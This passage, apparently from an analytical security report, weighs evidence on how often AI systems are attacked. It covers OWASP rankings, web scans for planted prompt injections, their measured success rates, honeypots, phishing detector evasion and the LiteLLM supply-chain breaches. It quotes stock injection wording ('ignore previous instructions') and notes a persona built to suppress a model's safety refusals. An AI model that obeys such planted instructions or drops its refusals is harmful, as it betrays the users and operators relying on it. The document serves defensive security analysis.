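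Vendors' policies may reinforce this pattern. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how 264 AI vendors handle vulnerability reports, describes it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary software flaws. A vendor can leave that question open if it can treat a report as a breach of a familiar security goal, such as preventing outsiders from running code on its servers. A prompt injection that lets an attacker run code should therefore be more likely to enter the records than one that only produces a misleading summary.

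Specialist databases have not filled the gap. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found only 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on the AI Vulnerability Database's website, with no vulnerabilities dated after 2023. By comparison, the CVE system had about 140,000 entries by August 2020. Some of the specialist entries don't concern attacks. One describes a model that rated neutral sentences about films as positive or negative depending on the country they mentioned.

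A database built around attacks on models shows nearly the opposite of what the CVE studies found. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks in a dataset based on ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE. Of these attacks, 53.6% targeted the model, 35.2% its data and 11.2% its deployment. The organisers of each database choose what to collect, and their choices can determine which kind of weakness appears to dominate.

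### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover weaknesses and attacks that are never recorded in a database. According to Spring and colleagues, early work by Kumar and colleagues in 2020 identified the tracking, scoring and handling of ML vulnerabilities as a gap in practice. A 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues collected reports of real poisoning and evasion attacks. It established that such attacks happen outside the laboratory, but not how many companies give attackers the access they need.

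Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) later studied that access in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. They asked 271 people who worked with AI up to 43 questions, including who could access their training data, submit inputs to their models and see the outputs. They recruited through social media, professional online groups and personal contacts, so the respondents aren't a random sample of the industry.

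For each of the six kinds of attack the researchers examined, including poisoning, evasion and model extraction, some respondents' systems gave outsiders the necessary access. But published attacks often required control of a larger share of the training data, or more queries, than respondents' systems typically allowed. Outsiders could generally either query a model and see its answers or not reach it at all.

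Respondents' data also often had fewer features than the data researchers use. Small changes to an input can fool a model more easily when the input has more features, so results from attacks on images may overstate how easily an outsider could fool an ordinary business's machine-learning model that uses a few dozen numbers.

These results describe opportunities for attack, but they don't show whether an attacker with access to both the model and a weakly protected server would attack the model.

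A larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 experts in late 2025 about AI risks in general. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated the severity of 24 risks over the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The five rated most severe were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information.

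The weapons and cyberattacks category covers people using AI as a tool, for example to write malware. It doesn't measure concern about attacks on machine-learning systems, so the ranking can't show whether experts worry more about stolen passwords or about models being fooled. Saeri and colleagues also describe the ratings as summaries of expert belief, not measured frequencies.

### OWASP's 2026 ranking

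OWASP's list for applications built on language models addresses attacks on AI systems more directly. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that in the new edition, published on 4 August 2026, votes made up 75% of the weight. The other 25% came from data on 6,639 incidents in public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI.

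The table combines the new ranking from SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* with the previous ranks and the advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled by hand. They used the 2025 definitions, some of which have since changed.

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 17 |
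| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | 44 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (exhausting capacity or running up costs) | 10 | 17 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 0 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the index used to find documents) | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | 12 |

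Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident data alone. It can still come first because of how votes and incidents are weighted. In an invented scoring system where votes and incidents each give a risk between 0 and 10 points, a risk with 10 for votes and 0 for incidents gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5. A risk with 10 for incidents would need more than about 6.7 for votes to overtake it.

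Help Net Security reports that misinformation moved the other way, rising two places, and that it ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. However, the category includes mistakes a model makes without an attacker, so a high count doesn't show that attackers prefer it to prompt injection.

### Why so few prompt injections are on record

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", arguing that companies work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach a public database. If so, the record understates the danger. A follower of Schneier could instead argue that attackers seldom need prompt injection, because stolen passwords and unpatched servers give them what they want.

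The number of recorded attacks depends on three things:

recorded attacks = attempts × share that succeed × share of successes that get recorded

With invented numbers, very different situations produce the same count:

| Situation | Attempts | Succeed | Get recorded | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defences are strong | 100,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| Attackers rarely try | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
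| Victims rarely notice or report | 10,000 | 10% | 1% | 10 |

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated published defences, which makes the first explanation doubtful if "defence" means making the model resist attacks. Such defences may still stop careless attackers. Limiting what a fooled model can do is more promising, and OWASP recommends it on the assumption that an attacker will eventually fool the model.

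The rest of OWASP's ranking suggests that many companies have not yet imposed those limits. Help Net Security reports that excessive agency rose to third place because of both the votes and the incident data. If companies often give models too much power, at least some injections should succeed and do damage. Practitioners are also very worried about the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP found that their concern closely matches the incidents, so concern and effort don't always keep a problem out of the records.

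OWASP could support its explanation by showing that companies with weaker defences suffer more successful injections, or that well-defended companies block large numbers of attempts. The published accounts of its explanation include no such figures. Scans of the web for planted prompts can help estimate how often attackers attempt injections, but not how often they succeed.

Even if attackers seldom need prompt injection, their preferences can't fully explain a low count in the vulnerability databases that supply part of OWASP's data. An entry in these databases doesn't require an attack, because researchers can find and report flaws whether or not criminals are interested in them.

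Classification may explain more of it. When Shifat and colleagues allowed several labels per advisory, prompt injection applied to 18 of their advisories (18%), more than all but two of the other risks. Most of those also had a label for what the software did with the model's output or for the power it gave the model. If OWASP gave each record only one label, it could have filed many injections under the resulting damage or the faulty code. Injections that exploit only the model would often have no record to count.

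The vote measures what practitioners worry about, as Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told the security company ReversingLabs. He also said the incident data measures what has caused real harm, but that data includes flaws that may never have harmed anyone and misses attacks that nobody noticed. Prompt injection's low count is therefore weak evidence that attackers prefer conventional methods.

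## What is observed in deployed systems

Field measurements, unlike vulnerability databases, record what people try on systems in use when no researcher has asked them to. They come from companies that run trained detectors, from scans of public web pages, and from honeypots, which are decoy servers that log whoever connects.

### Phishing pages that a detector was unsure about

In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a commercial phishing detector at a security company they call Sigma. The detector uses deep learning to measure how closely a web page resembles the sites of well-known brands. It passes a page that matches a brand's genuine site. It treats a page that closely resembles one without matching it as phishing, and a page that resembles none as the harmless page of an unknown company. Pages with intermediate similarity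 go into a queue for staff to inspect.

Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a commercial detector that also relies on deep learning. In July 2022 alone, its output was uncertain for about 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority looked different from anything in the training data. The researchers attribute most of the detector's failures to natural variation that its developers couldn't have predicted.

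They also examined a small subset of the other pages to see what might have confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reproduces their counts for 100 phishing pages. The counts add up to more than 100 because a page can combine several tricks.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
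| No company name | 16 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |

Phishers have known these tricks for decades. The tricks still work because blurring or stretching a logo lowers its measured resemblance to the brand below the level at which the detector blocks the page, while a hurried person still recognises the brand. Like the teams in the MLSEC contest, phishers can evade the model without gradients.

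Similar tricks still worked in 2026. *TraceScope* (2026) describes phishers who send victims to a generic "security update" page with no logo. Existing visual detectors caught at most about 12% of such pages, and the paper's proposed system caught 56%.

A phishing page must also fool the person who sees it. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages that had got past Sigma's detector to 126 people who didn't know the study was about phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants recognised other pages as suspicious. Distorting a page more heavily may therefore get it past the detector but make it less likely to fool the victim.

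The 100 pages are weaker evidence about attackers' intentions. A logo may be blurry because the phisher copied a poor image, and *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* points out that only the phisher could confirm whether the blur was deliberate. The way the samples were selected also limits the evidence, because in a design like Sigma's, a page that the detector confidently classifies as harmless never reaches the queue. A collection of uncertain cases would therefore not include a page whose maker used gradients to push the resemblance far below the threshold.

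### Facebook's layered spam defence

Facebook's spam detection has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, such as a spammer sending many variations of a message to learn which ones get through. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach.

Fooling one model isn't enough to defeat a layered spam filter, as an invented example shows. Suppose a filter has four layers, and each independently lets through 30% of spam. Of 10,000 spam messages, 81 pass all four. If a spammer finds a way to fool the last layer every time, 270 get through, and the other three layers still stop 97.3%. Real layers are unlikely to be independent, since a message that gets past one may be more likely to get past the next, so the benefit of adding layers is probably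 smaller.

The spammer also learns very little from the system, because its verdict combines several layers and arrives after a delay. A spammer whose message disappears can't tell which change mattered, or whether a model judged the message at all. This would also make it very hard to estimate a gradient from the verdicts. Xu, Goossen and colleagues at Facebook (2021) also write in *Deep Entity Classification* that a practical classifier for abusive accounts needs carefully designed features that attackers can't easily manipulate.

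According to Apruzzese and colleagues, only a small portion of malicious activity gets past Facebook's spam detector, and evading it takes huge effort. One of them worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, so this is partly the company's own assessment. The case supports their point that real attackers face a whole system, much of which has nothing to do with the model. It doesn't show that spammers give up on the detector and break into Facebook's servers instead.

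### Why nobody has caught an attacker using gradients

Apruzzese and colleagues found no case in the AI Incident Database that involved gradients, but they couldn't rule such attacks out. Even in a reported attack, a page altered with gradients might look much like one altered by guesswork. They therefore call for forensic methods that could tell the two apart.

They also quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who thinks that calculating the altered input takes less effort than building a tool that can produce varied attacks with no obvious common mark for defenders to recognise. If he is right, gradient attacks are absent more because attackers lack ready-made tools than because they lack mathematical skill, and that could change quickly if someone published or sold such a tool.

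### Google's scan for planted instructions

Indirect prompt injections are easier to look for because attackers may leave them on public web pages. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a search of Common Crawl, whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages each.

Searching for suspicious phrases mostly turns up articles about prompt injection. Google's team therefore filtered the pages in three steps:

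1. They searched for common signatures, such as "if you are an AI".
2. Gemini, Google's language model, classified the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged in the document or looked out of place.
3. People reviewed the results.

Most of the injections they found fell into six categories.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Pranks | Invisible text tells AI systems to change their tone |
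| Guidance | An author asks for summaries to include relevant context |
| Search promotion | A business tells assistants to recommend it over others |
| Deterrence | A page sends AI readers to another page that never finishes loading |
| Data theft | A site's author experiments with extracting data |
| Destruction | A command would delete all the files on the user's machine |

Google counts only the last two categories as malicious, and found little sophistication in them. In 2025, researchers had published working prompts for stealing data, but Google's team saw no significant use of them. The team also thought the deletion commands were unlikely to succeed.

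The team repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend.

Google gives two reasons for attackers' past lack of interest in injections. Attackers considered them exotic and difficult, and AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably even when an injection worked. The second reason is more convincing, since planting a sentence on a web page takes almost no effort. Google expects more and better attacks as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate their work.

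### Who plants the instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, give the counts that Google leaves out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They checked the 27,860 matches by grouping similar ones and inspecting them by hand. Of these, 12,075 were real injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Another 3,312 came from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet.

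The researchers sorted all 15,387 injections by apparent aim. Some have more than one.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Override the AI's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
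| Extract confidential data | 13 |

Site operators placed 78.4% of these injections themselves, and only 1.4% came from users' comments and similar contributions. The most common wording tells the AI to ignore its previous instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class such requests as offensive, but a site owner may only want to spoil the results for companies that copy the site's text. Google classed a similar trap, the page that never finishes loading, as deterrence.

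The number of injections on the web is therefore a poor measure of crime. Fewer than one in a thousand injections in this collection tried to extract data. Another 157 contained commands meant to do damage, such as deleting a database.

Two security companies report more criminal intent. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections that Forcepoint researchers found on live websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the attackers' aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, the codes that programs use to gain access to a service. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found 22 injection techniques in use and regards injection as "actively weaponized". In one case, an attacker used a page to try to make an AI system approve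 an advertisement it should have rejected, so the goal, as with spam, was the model's mistake itself.

These reports are consistent with Google's. Forcepoint's researchers were looking for threats, and an archive of billions of pages can contain a handful of criminal ones even if most injections in it are pranks or defences. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. That inference is shaky, because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in Khodayari's collection, which come mostly from site operators, so people may just be copying phrases they have seen elsewhere.

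Google and Khodayari both found that data theft is rare on public pages. This is reassuring about the filtering, but they searched the same archive with similar methods, so both would miss the same things.

### What the scans miss

Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound for two reasons. A search for known phrases can't find an injection that uses new wording, and it may miss one that is obfuscated, in another language or inside an image. A site can also show its injection only to AI agents and give an archive's crawler a page without it.

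Common Crawl also leaves out email, companies' internal documents, anything behind a login, and most social media. This affects the count of attempted thefts more than the count of pranks, because someone who wants a particular company's files would do better to email its assistant, as in EchoLeak, than to plant text on a web page and wait for the assistant to visit. The 13 attempts to extract data are therefore very weak evidence about what arrives in inboxes.

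### Whether the planted instructions work

A hidden command on a web page is evidence of an attempted attack, but it doesn't show that any AI system obeyed the command. SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions* blurs this distinction in its account of the commands Forcepoint found on such pages. It says they "allowed" the deletion of a backup folder and a $5,000 PayPal payment, which sounds as if both had happened.

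To test how often real injections work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the code behind the page), the server's raw response, and a snapshot of the page's structure as a browser displays it. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

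Injections succeeded most often when models received the page as plain text, at a rate of 3.9% across all models and 8.0% for the small ones. Most site owners hide their injections, for example in white text on a white background. Converting the page to plain text removes the signs that the passage was hidden, so it looks like ordinary content. The success rate for the raw response was 0.2%, partly because long inputs exceeded some models' limits and produced errors instead of summaries. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

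These rates are far below those of Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who adapted each attack to its target, whereas most injections on web pages are fixed strings. Khodayari's test also measured only whether a summary changed. An agent with tools might behave differently, and most of the 100 prompts probably asked for nothing harmful. The low rate is evidence that today's planted text is crude, and a determined attacker could succeed far more often.

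The figures may also help explain OWASP's low incident count for prompt injection, since few people plant harmful instructions on web pages and most planted instructions fail. For email, neither the frequency of planted instructions nor their failure rate is known.

### What visitors to decoy model servers want

Honeypots record a different group of attackers, who look for model servers that companies have left open to the internet. Many of these decoys imitate Ollama, a program for running downloaded models on one's own machine.

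Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, ran one such decoy on cloud and university networks for 84 days. It recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs checking whether a server was there, what software it ran and which models it offered.

Other honeypots recorded the same behaviour. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports on honeypots that received 80,000 requests of this kind, and ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* reports more than 91,000 attempts in total. Between February and June 2026, Zenity Labs saw tens of thousands of similar checks from hundreds of addresses. None of the checks carried an exploit.

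Some visitors first send a question to test whether a model answers. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found that exact question repeatedly in his honeypot's logs. He thinks the senders are looking for open models to use at someone else's expense, not necessarily to exploit. In that case, the weakness is the missing login, a conventional software problem.

Fewer visitors tried to exploit known types of software flaw. In a campaign from October 2025 into January 2026, attackers gave Ollama's model-download function a malicious address, which made the server connect to a machine they controlled. This is server-side request forgery, the same type of flaw that Microsoft's testers found in a video application. Security Boulevard reports 1,688 attack sessions within 48 hours over Christmas. Elzer and colleagues also recorded attempts to run code, install cryptocurrency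 miners and reach files outside the permitted folder.

The traffic also included attempts to manipulate the model, including prompt injection, requests for confidential information and efforts to make it use tools. These attempts were a minority of the traffic, but this is weak evidence for Schneier's argument because one automated scanner can send thousands of requests. The totals therefore reflect how many requests scanners send more than how many attackers prefer each method. Some of the scanners may belong to researchers.

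The decoys also gave visitors little reason to attack the model. An exposed model server with no mailbox, documents or spam filter attached has nothing that an injection could steal or get past. The decoy in *OllamaDrama* had no language model behind it, so anyone who tried to manipulate one would soon have noticed that the replies were wrong. People who send injections by email would never visit such a server. The honeypots are good evidence that attackers look for unprotected model servers on a large scale, but they can't show how those attackers would divide their effort if the model gave access to something valuable.

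Some attackers target both the software and the model's learned behavior on the same server. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three operators using its decoys to power their own hacking tools. One of them needed only an unprotected server to reach the model, but had also given an AI agent a persona designed to suppress the model's safety refusals.

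## Breaches through ordinary software, suppliers and credentials

LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets an application send requests to more than 100 language models. It needs an access key for every provider it contacts, and it often runs on machines that also hold database passwords and cloud credentials. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. Twice in 2026, attackers published malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), without exploiting anything a model had learned.

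### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The first attack began with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Its developers used GitHub workflows, which can run automatically when someone proposes a change to the code. According to Akamai (2026), one workflow was misconfigured, and attackers exploited it in late February to steal an access token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. Aqua replaced some but not all of its credentials, so the attackers kept their access.

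On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the group also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy inside other projects' workflows. A tag is a label for one version of the code. Projects set up to use an old, trusted version received the attackers' code instead.

LiteLLM also ran Trivy in the automated process that tests and publishes its new versions. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, lists three mistakes. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version. All the steps of the process shared one environment, so the scanner could reach whatever the publishing step needed. LiteLLM also kept permanent publishing credentials in environment variables, which programs in the process could read.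 The malicious version of Trivy copied LiteLLM's token for publishing on PyPI.

The attackers used this token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on 24 March, bypassing LiteLLM's normal release process. The malware collected cloud keys, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and the keys that applications use to call OpenAI and Anthropic models. In version 1.82.8, the malware was in a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so it ran even if no program on the machine used LiteLLM. Someone could have installed LiteLLM without knowing, because other packages, including some agent frameworks, install it automatically.

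#### The exposure time

Dholakia and Jaff write that the two versions were live for about 40 minutes, a figure many news reports repeat. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counts more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI, which runs the index, counted 119,000 downloads, which is hard to reconcile with the malicious versions being available for only 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute. Even if every install had fetched a malicious version, the total after 40 minutes would have been only about 80,000. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the quarantine later still, about three hours after the first upload.

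#### How many organisations

In August two security companies published estimates based on files the attackers had stolen. Hudson Rock (2026) analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK analysed about 434,000 files and named more than 2,500 organisations. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) calls the datasets separate, but the file counts are so close that both companies may have analysed copies of the same archive. If so, their agreement helps check the analysis but is not independent evidence about the attack.

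Neither figure counts victims. CloudSEK told The Hacker News that a listing, such as those for Nvidia and Siemens, is about whose systems the files came from. It doesn't establish that anyone used the stolen credentials. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* mentions 434,000 potentially exposed "pipelines", but CloudSEK says the number refers to captured files and events. The estimates could also be too low, since Hudson Rock found that many files contain passwords and keys but nothing that identifies their owner.

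Few organisations have confirmed harm. The recruitment company Mercor said that the malicious LiteLLM versions affected it and that it had contained unauthorised activity. The security company Checkmarx traced an intrusion to the Trivy attack. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, traced the theft of about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account to the same attack. The FBI warned in July that criminals would probably use credentials from the campaign long after the original thefts, because a stolen key works until its owner revokes it.

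### October: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM tightened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes signed packages, temporary publishing credentials and a rule that only an account tied to one laptop in the company's office could publish. The next attacker bypassed all these controls by starting from a different part of the company.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's final account. On 27 May someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file in a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running agents that propose code changes. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

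The agents needed access to GitHub. LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub organisation, rather than a limited account made for the purpose. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token. The token gave the attacker control of every repository, and GitHub did not require a second login factor even for sensitive changes.

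Over the following days the attacker used GitHub's workflows to extract more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. The attacker then tried to get a change to the release process approved in the normal way. When that failed, they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and make the process build from a malicious repository. The repository's name, Berri-AI/litellm, differed from the real one's by a hyphen.

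Publishing normally required approval from the account tied to the office laptop, but earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. On 21 October the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own process then signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token alone would have been enough to remove the approval rule, and they think the attacker used several accounts to attract less attention.

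#### What the first account got wrong

The company gave a different explanation on the day of the attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that LiteLLM suspected a recently patched vulnerability in an internal installation that was open to the internet. The company believed the attacker had found GitHub tokens in that installation's logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes included a user's token in a response, and the installation could have logged it.

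Under the first explanation, the attack might have been a combined one, depending on whether the language model or the ordinary code around it had put the token into the response. The final account rules this out, because the attacker used a published key and took a token that staff themselves had stored in the platform. LiteLLM (2026) has since marked its earlier post as partly inaccurate. News reports from that week still give the first explanation, so an incident count based on them could put this attack in the wrong category.

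#### What the thieves tried first

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026, The Record) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The security company Socket says LiteLLM gets 23 million downloads a week, so this would be about a fifth of all downloads in that time. PyPI's estimate for March was 40–50%. More users may have learned to install a specific version instead of the latest one, but the figures come from different companies and may not count the same things.

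About four and a half hours after the theft began, the attacker was testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The attacker first checked whether the credentials were valid and which AI models they gave access to on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. In a few cases the attacker then listed the account's users, roles and keys. Wiz links this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run models through someone else's account at the owner's expense. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by the release.

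The attacker had shown the same interest inside LiteLLM. Jensen and Wang report that the attacker tried to find more keys in the company's internal systems, "with a primary focus on upstream inference API tokens", the keys LiteLLM uses to call other companies' models.

### ShadowRay

Both attacks on LiteLLM needed a stolen secret, but ShadowRay, a campaign against servers running the computing framework Ray, did not. Ray divides heavy work, such as training a model, among a cluster of machines. A user can submit any program as a job, and the cluster runs it. The interface for submitting jobs did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it over the internet could run code on the cluster.

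Ray's missing login is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that it was a vulnerability. Ray is designed to run submitted code, and Anyscale had told users in its documentation to keep Ray inside a controlled network. In the company's view, the fault lay with customers who had exposed their clusters. The CVE record is labelled "disputed", so some security scanners did not warn about the missing login.

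Anyscale had a point about Ray's purpose, but a default that is safe only behind a correctly configured network leaves no protection when someone makes a mistake, as many people did. The weakness is conventional whether the fault lies in Ray's code, for not requiring a login, or in customers' configuration, for not shielding Ray. The dispute matters mainly for deciding who has to fix the weakness.

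The security company Oligo named the campaign in March 2024 and reported that it had begun the previous September. The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners to make money from the clusters' computing power. They could also take what the clusters' jobs could access, including database passwords, SSH keys and tokens for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack. An intruder with this much control could have altered a model during training, but attackers can make money from theft and mining without knowing what the model does.

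In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign that exploited the same missing login. This time the attackers used Ray's job scheduling to spread from one exposed cluster to others. They limited how much processing power the miners used to make owners less likely to notice. They could also use the machines to flood other sites with traffic. Oligo thought a language model had written some of their scripts. It also counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Like CloudSEK's number, this count measures exposure, not successful attacks.

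### Applying the sorting test

Every step below would work against hand-written rules but not against a correct set-up, so the sorting test classes it as conventional.

| Step | Correct set-up that would have stopped it |
|---|---|
| Someone steals a token through Trivy's workflow | Outsiders can't trigger workflows that have access to secrets |
| TeamPCP redirects Trivy's version tags | Aqua replaces every credential after the first theft |
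| The malicious scanner copies LiteLLM's publishing token | The scanner runs separately from the publishing step |
| TeamPCP uploads malicious versions in March | Publishing credentials expire before a thief can use them |
| An attacker enters LiteLLM's agent platform in October | LiteLLM revokes the master key in May |
| The attacker takes control of all repositories | The platform's token allows only the changes its agents need to make |
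| The attacker publishes version 1.107.0 | No single account can switch off the release restrictions |
| Thieves test stolen AWS credentials | The credentials have already expired |
| Attackers run jobs on exposed Ray clusters | Ray requires a login, or the network blocks outsiders |

The method used in the March attack evidently didn't depend on the target having a language model. TeamPCP also published malicious versions of the package for Telnyx, a telephone and messaging service. PyPI traces both attacks to a token exposed through Trivy. The malicious Telnyx versions stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than the LiteLLM ones.

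This reuse is good evidence for one part of the argument about attacker competence. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* quotes Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs, who counts five software ecosystems in TeamPCP's campaign. The group used skills and stolen credentials from one part of the campaign to break into the next, and none of its members needed to know how to fool a model. But a group that lives by stealing credentials had no particular reason to consider attacking models, and the campaign doesn't show that TeamPCP considered the idea and rejected it.

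### What was specific to AI

The break-ins would still be possible if hand-written rules replaced all language models, but LiteLLM would hold far less worth stealing. The sorting test classifies the weakness an attacker exploits, not the attacker's motive. In these cases AI mostly changed the motive by raising V, the value of success in the expected-gain calculation, without making the target's software weaker.

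It is uncertain how far TeamPCP was targeting AI in March. Trend Micro concludes that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure and describes gateways like LiteLLM as "high-value collateral", because they concentrate keys and cloud credentials. Raj calls the pattern deliberate, since the group chose tools that run close to valuable secrets. The two views are compatible. LiteLLM was one of many projects that ran Trivy, and once the group had LiteLLM's publishing token, the many keys near LiteLLM were an obvious reason to use it. Evidence of interest in AI is much clearer for October, when the attacker looked for model keys inside LiteLLM and then tested which models the customers' credentials could reach.

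Microsoft (2026) describes three other intrusions, into servers running LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra. RAGFlow uses a company's documents to answer questions, and Kestra automates sequences of tasks.

The LiteLLM intruder probably combined two software flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the server, and the other could let an outsider bypass the login. The intruder copied the gateway's secrets, then used a database password found among them to collect more keys, both from model providers and those LiteLLM had issued to its own users. The intruder also prepared the server for mining cryptocurrency and removed the start-up entries of miners that other criminals had apparently installed.

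The attack on RAGFlow was more closely tailored to AI. The intruder added code that copied the model's name and the provider's key whenever an administrator entered a key, and left the application working normally. This required some knowledge of how RAGFlow stores its settings, but none of how a language model works. Microsoft saw no cryptocurrency miner there. In Kestra, the intruder probably bypassed the login, created a workflow that ran commands, searched neighbouring applications for secrets and installed a miner. Kestra can automate work unrelated to AI, so this case is weaker evidence of what makes AI systems attractive to attackers.

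Thieves can make money from stolen model access, as they do from stolen computing power. A thief with a model key can use the model for free or sell access to others. As an invented example, suppose a key allows $2,000 of use a day, the thief sells that access at a quarter of the price, and the victim notices after five days. The thief earns $2,500 and the victim owes $10,000. A spending limit makes the key less valuable to a thief, who would earn only $125 in this example if the limit were $100 a day.

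The other AI-specific factor is the number of keys in one place. A company that uses five model providers through a gateway has at least five valuable keys on one server, where a single flaw can expose them all. LiteLLM's security posts for 2026 describe several such flaws, including an SQL injection in the code that checks users' keys, several ways to bypass the login, and a fault that could write users' keys into logs when a custom safety check was running.

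### Which attacks come to light

An attack on a supplier is unusually hard to keep secret, because thousands of outsiders receive the malicious code. In March, PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the malicious upload. Investigators could compare the compromised version with the public source code, find the address it sent data to and count the downloads. LiteLLM also had to disclose the attack, because its users needed to change their passwords.

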